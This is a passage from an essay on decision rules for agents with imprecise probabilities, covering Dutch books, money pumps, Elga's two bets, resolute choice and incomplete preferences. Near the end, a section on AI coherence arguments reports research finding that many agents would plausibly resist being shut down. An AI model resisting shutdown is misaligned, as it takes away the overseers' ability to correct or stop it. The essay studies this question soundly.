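Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat this aversion to information as another sign of irrationality. In their example with the urn, the agent can choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" immediately, or it can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses immediately, it takes "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3. If it waits, it knows it will bet on red, so waiting is worth only 1/3. It would therefore give up almost a third of the prize to avoid free information.

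Siniscalchi answers that the agent values commitment, not ignorance, because choosing immediately prevents its later self from switching to red. If it could commit to a plan with or without the information, the information could never hurt, because the agent could plan to ignore it. He also gives a version where information is useful. Without it, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone, and its best option is worth 1/3. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can bet on black when it isn't and still win when it is, which would be worth 2/3. But it knows that it would switch to red and end up with 1/3, so its lack of commitment exactly cancels the benefit of the information.

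This is a good diagnosis, but the agent still loses something. An agent that could keep to its plans would get 2/3 in either case without paying anyone. Dynamic consistency therefore has practical value even for someone who sees nothing irrational in changing preferences.

With rectangular sets, the agent keeps to its plans only if it fixes its set in advance. If it builds a new set for whatever it is about to learn, the urn is worth 2/3 when it expects no information and 1/3 when it expects to learn whether the ball is yellow. The agent would then also pay to avoid the information.

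The infra-Bayesian agent has no such reason to pay if learning the answer doesn't change the environment. Suppose it plans to keep its ticket on the coin after either answer, and it learns that there was a match. Heads now has a weight of p/2, and the constant is (1 − p)/2, from the chance of winning after a mismatch. Keeping the ticket is worth p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. Selling is worth 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 plus the same constant, which is 0 at worst. The worst-case total for selling is therefore 0.2, so the agent keeps its ticket.

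But if its plan had been to sell after either answer, the constant would be 0.2. Keeping the ticket after a match would then be worth p/2 + 0.2, which is 0.2 at worst, while selling would be worth 0.4. The agent would sell, although keeping the ticket in both cases is the better plan. Keeping the ticket works as a hedge only if the agent does it after both answers, so the agent can't correct this mistake one branch at a time.

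## Can such an agent be exploited?

In the last section, a maximin agent that updated each distribution separately sold its ticket on a fair coin too cheaply after learning whether the coin matched an unrelated event. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the agent the ticket, which pays 1 on heads, for 0.49 and then revealing whether there was a match. The agent values the ticket at 0 after either answer, so it sells the ticket back for 0.01 and loses 0.48 however the coin landed.

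A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, even though together they lose money whatever happens. In a *money pump*, an agent makes a series of choices and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Passing up a sure gain is a milder failing, because the agent is no poorer than when it began, although other choices would have made it richer whatever happened.

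### Sure losses

An agent with ordinary probabilities can still be exploited if it updates them badly. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a bookmaker can take from a predictor whose current probabilities differ from the average of those it will have after updating. If D is the largest difference for any event, the bookmaker can take up to D/(1 + D) of the predictor's initial wealth with certainty. For example, if the predictor now gives rain a probability of 0.6 but will give it 0.4 on average tomorrow, D is 0.2 and the loss can reach one sixth of its initial wealth.

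A maximin agent can't be exploited if no news arrives between bets. Suppose it accepts only bets whose worst-case expected value is at least zero. Then under any distribution in its credal set, every accepted bet has an expected value of at least zero. Their sum does too, so the bets together can't lose in every state. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes a general version of this result, for agents whose highest buying prices are lower than their lowest selling prices.

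A maximax agent that judges bets one at a time has no such protection. Suppose the probability of some event H can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet loses 15 if H is true and wins 10 otherwise, and another wins 10 if H is true and loses 15 otherwise. Their best-case expected values are 7.5 and 5, so the agent accepts both and loses 5 whether or not H is true.

Such an agent can avoid a sure loss by scoring all its bets as one package. A package that loses in every state has a negative expected value under every distribution, so its maximin, maximax and Hurwicz scores are all negative. An agent that starts with no bets, and takes a new one only if the score of all its bets together does not fall, never ends up with such a package.

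### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against credal sets is about a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers an agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookmaker offers the agent bet A, which loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise, and immediately afterwards bet B, which wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

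| Policy | If H is true | If H is false | Worst-case expected value | Best-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an agent is offered two bets on a proposition H. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false, while bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. A maximin agent that judges each bet alone refuses both, because each could lose 10, and so misses the sure gain. An expected-value agent accepts A if its probability for H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Elga's main premise is that if a rational agent knows about both bets in advance and its opinion of H stays the same, it must take at least one. He admits that he has no further argument for this premise.

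Passing up a sure gain isn't always irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent more money. If the agent never stops accepting, it has to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it passes up a larger sure gain, even if it maximises expected utility. But Elga's agent has only four policies to compare, so this example doesn't justify its passing up a sure gain.

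Elga considers several ways to make an agent with a credal set take at least one of the bets. The agent could use the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but that would again derive exact betting odds from vague evidence, which credal sets were meant to avoid. It could narrow its range to fit whatever it has just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make it more confident of rain. It could also plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, her choice about B has the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered her A, so he sees no reason for her to treat the two cases differently.

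In his 2010 paper, Elga counted maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but he withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maximin agent that foresees both offers can work backwards. If it has accepted A, adding B raises its worst case from −5 to 5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too and end up with 0. Since 5 is better than 0, it accepts A and then B. This also answers the point about Sally, because the agent treats B differently only when it holds A, and holding A changes the consequences of accepting B.

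None of the four rules chooses "neither" from the table, because "both" is better under every distribution. Maximin and minimax regret choose both bets, while maximax chooses A alone. The Hurwicz rule chooses both if the weight on the worst case is above about 0.43 and A alone if it is below.

Other philosophers reject more of Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also defends imprecise models against him. Elga's own correction is enough to defend maximin against his argument.

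### Offers that come as a surprise

Planning ahead doesn't help if the agent doesn't expect bet B. It refuses A, whose worst case is −5, and then refuses B, whose worst case is −7.5. An expected-value agent would take at least one of the bets even without foresight.

The maximin agent does better if it can put a probability on the second offer. Suppose B will follow with probability r, whether or not H is true. Accepting A, and then B if it comes, has a worst-case expected value of

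5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5,

so the agent accepts A if r is above one half. If it knows only a range for r, it uses the lowest value. An agent that has seen many such pairs could learn that the second bet usually follows, but one that never learned this would forgo 5,000 over 1,000 pairs.

Gustafsson holds that a money-pump argument is compelling only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. By that standard, the surprise doesn't show that maximin is irrational, only that expected value has a practical advantage, since it lets an agent combine decisions sensibly without predicting which ones it will face.

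### Pumps that survive foresight

An agent that compares options by minimax regret can lose money even if it foresees every offer. The earlier acts A = (0, 2, 1), B = (1, 0, 2) and C = (2, 1, 0) give payoffs in three states. In pairwise choices, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it owns A, and a trader offers to leave it alone for a fee of 0.1. If the agent declines, the trader will offer to swap A for B. If it declines that too, the trader will offer to swap A for C.

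The agent reasons backwards from the end. It would take C over A at the last step, so at the middle step it would effectively choose between B and C, and would take B. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus a fee of 0.1. The largest regret is 1.9 for B and 1.1 for A minus the fee, so the agent pays the fee, although it could have kept A for free by declining every offer. This is Gustafsson's money pump for cyclic preferences.

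Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule don't produce cyclic preferences, so the argument against them has to rely on their violations of the independence axiom. Gustafsson's strongest version uses choices like those in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Under maximin, a bet with a prize worth 1 is worth 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 1/3 on "red or yellow" and 2/3 on "black or yellow". Suppose the agent will get a bet on "red or yellow" if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. The agent's chance of winning is then 1/2, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls.

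After the toss, a trader will offer a swap for a fee of 0.1. The agent can exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or black for red. Before the toss, the trader offers to cancel these later offers for 0.05.

| Plan | Worst-case value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Decline every offer | 0.50 |
| Pay 0.05 to cancel the later offers | 0.45 |
| Swap after the toss for 0.1 | 0.40 |

Once the coin has landed, a maximin agent prefers to swap. After heads, it can have 2/3 − 0.1 instead of 1/3, and after tails, 1/3 − 0.1 instead of 0. A *naive* agent plans to decline everything and then swaps. A *sophisticated* agent predicts the swap, so it treats the plan to decline everything as unavailable and pays 0.05. It ends up 0.05 poorer in every state than if it had declined every offer.

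The same scheme works against a maximax agent, which prefers the opposite swaps, if the agent starts with "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails. It also works against an agent using the Hurwicz rule, unless the weight on the worst case is exactly one half or close enough that the fees outweigh the agent's preference. It fails against a minimax-regret agent because such an agent is indifferent between red and black, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

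One objection is that backward reasoning assumes, without justification, that an agent should expect to behave rationally even after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) accept this worry in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* and design a pump that avoids it. Gustafsson's pump for Ellsberg's choices avoids it in the same way. Suppose declining the first offer were rational. The agent would then reach the later offers without having made a mistake, so it should expect to remain rational and swap. But that makes declining worse than paying 0.05, so declining can't have been rational.

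### Sticking to the plan

A *resolute* agent decides to decline every offer and then does so, so it pays nothing. *Money Pump with Foresight*, which introduced an earlier pump that works against agents that reason backward, accepts that a resolute agent escapes exploitation and questions whether exploitability necessarily proves irrationality.

Gustafsson rejects six accounts of resolute choice. If the agent follows its plan while preferring the swap, it acts against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were defective. If making a plan removes its ability to swap, it has an option the original problem did not include. If it cares about keeping plans, it treats a past decision as a reason even though the circumstances that supported it are gone. Elga similarly thinks that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible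 than one against breaking mirrors.

These objections don't fully apply to an infra-Bayesian agent. After heads, its belief still includes the value of the ticket it would have received after tails. Let x be the probability of black. Keeping "red or yellow" is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × x = ½,

while swapping is worth ½ × (2/3 − 0.1) + ½ × x, which is about 0.28 at worst. The agent therefore prefers to keep its ticket and does not act against its preferences. Nor does it have to value plans for their own sake, because it still wants its whole policy to be safe against the worst urn.

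Gustafsson would still object, because his argument relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. This is essentially the consequentialism that Hanany and Klibanoff gave up to preserve dynamic consistency. The pump is a good argument against a sophisticated maximin agent, but it can't show that an agent that rejects separability will lose money.

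Siniscalchi prefers the alternative, in which the agent considers only plans that it will actually carry out. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes this approach for statistical rules, evaluating them with the beliefs the agent expects to use after seeing the data.

### Coherence arguments about AI

Researchers in AI safety have used exploitability to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent which can't be described as maximising expected utility will follow dominated strategies, and that advanced systems won't, so advanced systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem establishes the first step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem for expected utility and isn't about losing money. Dutch books constrain an agent's probabilities but don't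 determine its preferences, and Wald's complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a "coherence theorem".

The objection is correct, but the main way it gives to avoid exploitation is to have incomplete preferences, and a maximin agent's preferences are complete. *There are no coherence theorems* also says that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. This is true of his argument for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, but not of his money pump against Ellsberg's choices. A defender of maximin has to rely on resolute choice instead.

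There are also practical reasons to doubt the prediction. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and own something it wants, and may find it easier to deceive or threaten the agent than to money-pump it. Removing every inconsistency takes computation that the agent could use for something more useful. And the prediction rules out little unless the utility function is restricted, since any sequence of choices is optimal under some utility function.

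### Leaving some options unranked

An agent with a credal set could follow the *unanimity rule*, which Hill describes, and prefer one act to another only if every distribution in the set favours it. This rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up completeness, because the agent leaves acts unranked when its distributions disagree. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that such gaps in preferences are common in ordinary life and that decision theory should have advice for agents that have them.

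A careless agent of this kind is open to a money pump. Suppose one option, Safe, is worth 4 under both P1 and P2, and another, Gamble, is worth 0 under P1 and 10 under P2. The agent ranks neither above the other, so it may swap Safe for Gamble. For the same reason, it may then pay a fee of 1 to swap back, which leaves it with 3 under both distributions instead of the 4 it started with.

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy that prevents this: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. So an agent that has given up Safe keeps Gamble. If the agent foresees its choices and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes it act against a preference. Gustafsson answers that the lost chance to keep Safe is a sunk cost, so it should not affect the second swap. This may be a good objection to the policy as a principle of rationality, but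 an agent that follows the policy still avoids the pump and loses nothing by its own standards.

The policy also helps with Elga's bets, even if B comes as a surprise. Once B is offered, an agent that has refused A can see that it missed a sure 5. Refusing B as well would leave it with 0, which is worse than 5 under every distribution. Taking B alone is neither better nor worse than 5, so the policy requires it to accept B. The agent doesn't recover the sure gain, but it avoids a sequence of choices that is certainly inferior. A maximin agent ranks B alone below nothing, so it could accept B only by acting against its preferences.

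*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems need incomplete preferences. A related debate is about whether an AI system would let people shut it down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that, under certain conditions, agents act on their preferences about the results of being shut down, and many would plausibly resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that one of these conditions is backward induction, which some authors reject, as others reject independence and transitivity. So the assumptions behind money pumps also matter for predictions about shutdown.

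### Ignoring a free improvement

An agent can follow a rule that bookmakers can't exploit and still miss opportunities. Suppose act f pays 1 in both of two states, while g pays 1 in the first and 100 in the second. If the credal set contains the distribution that gives the first state probability 1, both acts have a worst-case expected value of 1. A maximin agent is therefore indifferent between f and g, although g never pays less and pays far more in the second state.

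The agent could break ties by choosing the act with the higher best case. It would then choose g, but its preferences would no longer be continuous. A lottery that pays 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, in either state, has a worst case of 1 + q, so the agent prefers it to g even if q is one in a million. When q is zero, the worst cases tie and the agent prefers g.

This loss of continuity doesn't create a money pump. Gustafsson notes that a related rule, which compares the chances of the worst outcomes first, violates continuity without leading to a sure loss. His argument for continuity shows only that some agents pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in their chances. The tie-breaking agent won't pay anything for g's extra 99, since even a tiny fee would lower its worst case. This sensitivity to tiny differences also makes the repair fragile, because an agent that estimates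 worst cases from data will rarely find an exact tie, and a negligible difference between them will override the 99.

The other rules have similar blind spots:

- Maximax chooses g over f, but is indifferent between (1, 100) and (100, 100) if it considers every distribution possible.
- The Hurwicz rule chooses g whenever it gives the best case any weight. With three states, it can still ignore an improvement to a payoff between the best and the worst.
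- Minimax regret chooses g if f and g are the only options. If the menu also contains (200, −200), both f and g have a largest regret of 199, in the first state, and the agent is indifferent between them.

The earlier remedy for conflicts with dominance works better, and for all four rules. The agent excludes distributions that give any state zero probability. If the second state must have a probability of at least 1 per cent, g is worth at least 1.99, and the agent's preferences stay continuous.

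### Judging one small decision at a time

A maximin agent has to consider what else it owns when judging a bet, unlike an expected-value agent with linear utility. For example, Elga's bet B is worth −7.5 to a maximin agent by itself, but it adds 10 to the value of the agent's holdings if the agent already has bet A.

An agent's existing bets can only partly affect the value of a new one. Let y be what the agent holds and x a new bet. Adding x changes the maximin value by an amount between x's worst-case and best-case expected values. The change is at least the worst case because x is worth at least that much under every distribution. It is at most the best case because x adds no more than that under the distribution that is worst for y. The agent can therefore accept a bet with a positive worst case, or reject one with a negative best case, without considering its other bets. It needs to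 consider them only when neither condition holds.

Even those bets can be evaluated separately if they concern unrelated matters and the credal set allows any possible distribution for one matter to be paired with any for the other. The worst cases for both bets can then occur together, so their values add. A household robot uncertain about tomorrow's weather and a visitor's habits could make a decision that depends on the weather separately from one that depends on the visitor. It would have to consider the two decisions together if both depended on the visitor.

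Maximax has the opposite problem. A maximax agent values B on its own at 10, but if the agent already holds A, adding B lowers its total by 7.5. The Hurwicz rule has the same problem in general, though for Elga's bets it disappears when the weight is exactly one half.

Minimax regret seems to do better here. If the agent can only accept or refuse a bet, its existing holdings cancel out of the comparison, so it accepts whenever the bet's largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. It would accept both of Elga's bets even without foresight. But ignoring its holdings also exposes it to a Dutch book. Suppose there are three states and every distribution over them is possible. A bookmaker offers three bets, each of which wins 1.1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other two. Refusing any one of them has a largest regret of 1.1, and accepting it has a largest regret of 1, so the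 agent accepts all three. Its total is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 in every state.

Reasoning backward doesn't prevent the exploitation, because the agent will accept the later bets whatever it does now, and those bets cancel too. The agent avoids exploitation only if it compares all eight combinations of bets at the start and commits to one. It then refuses every bet, because refusing them all has a largest regret of 1.1, while every other combination has a largest regret of at least 2.
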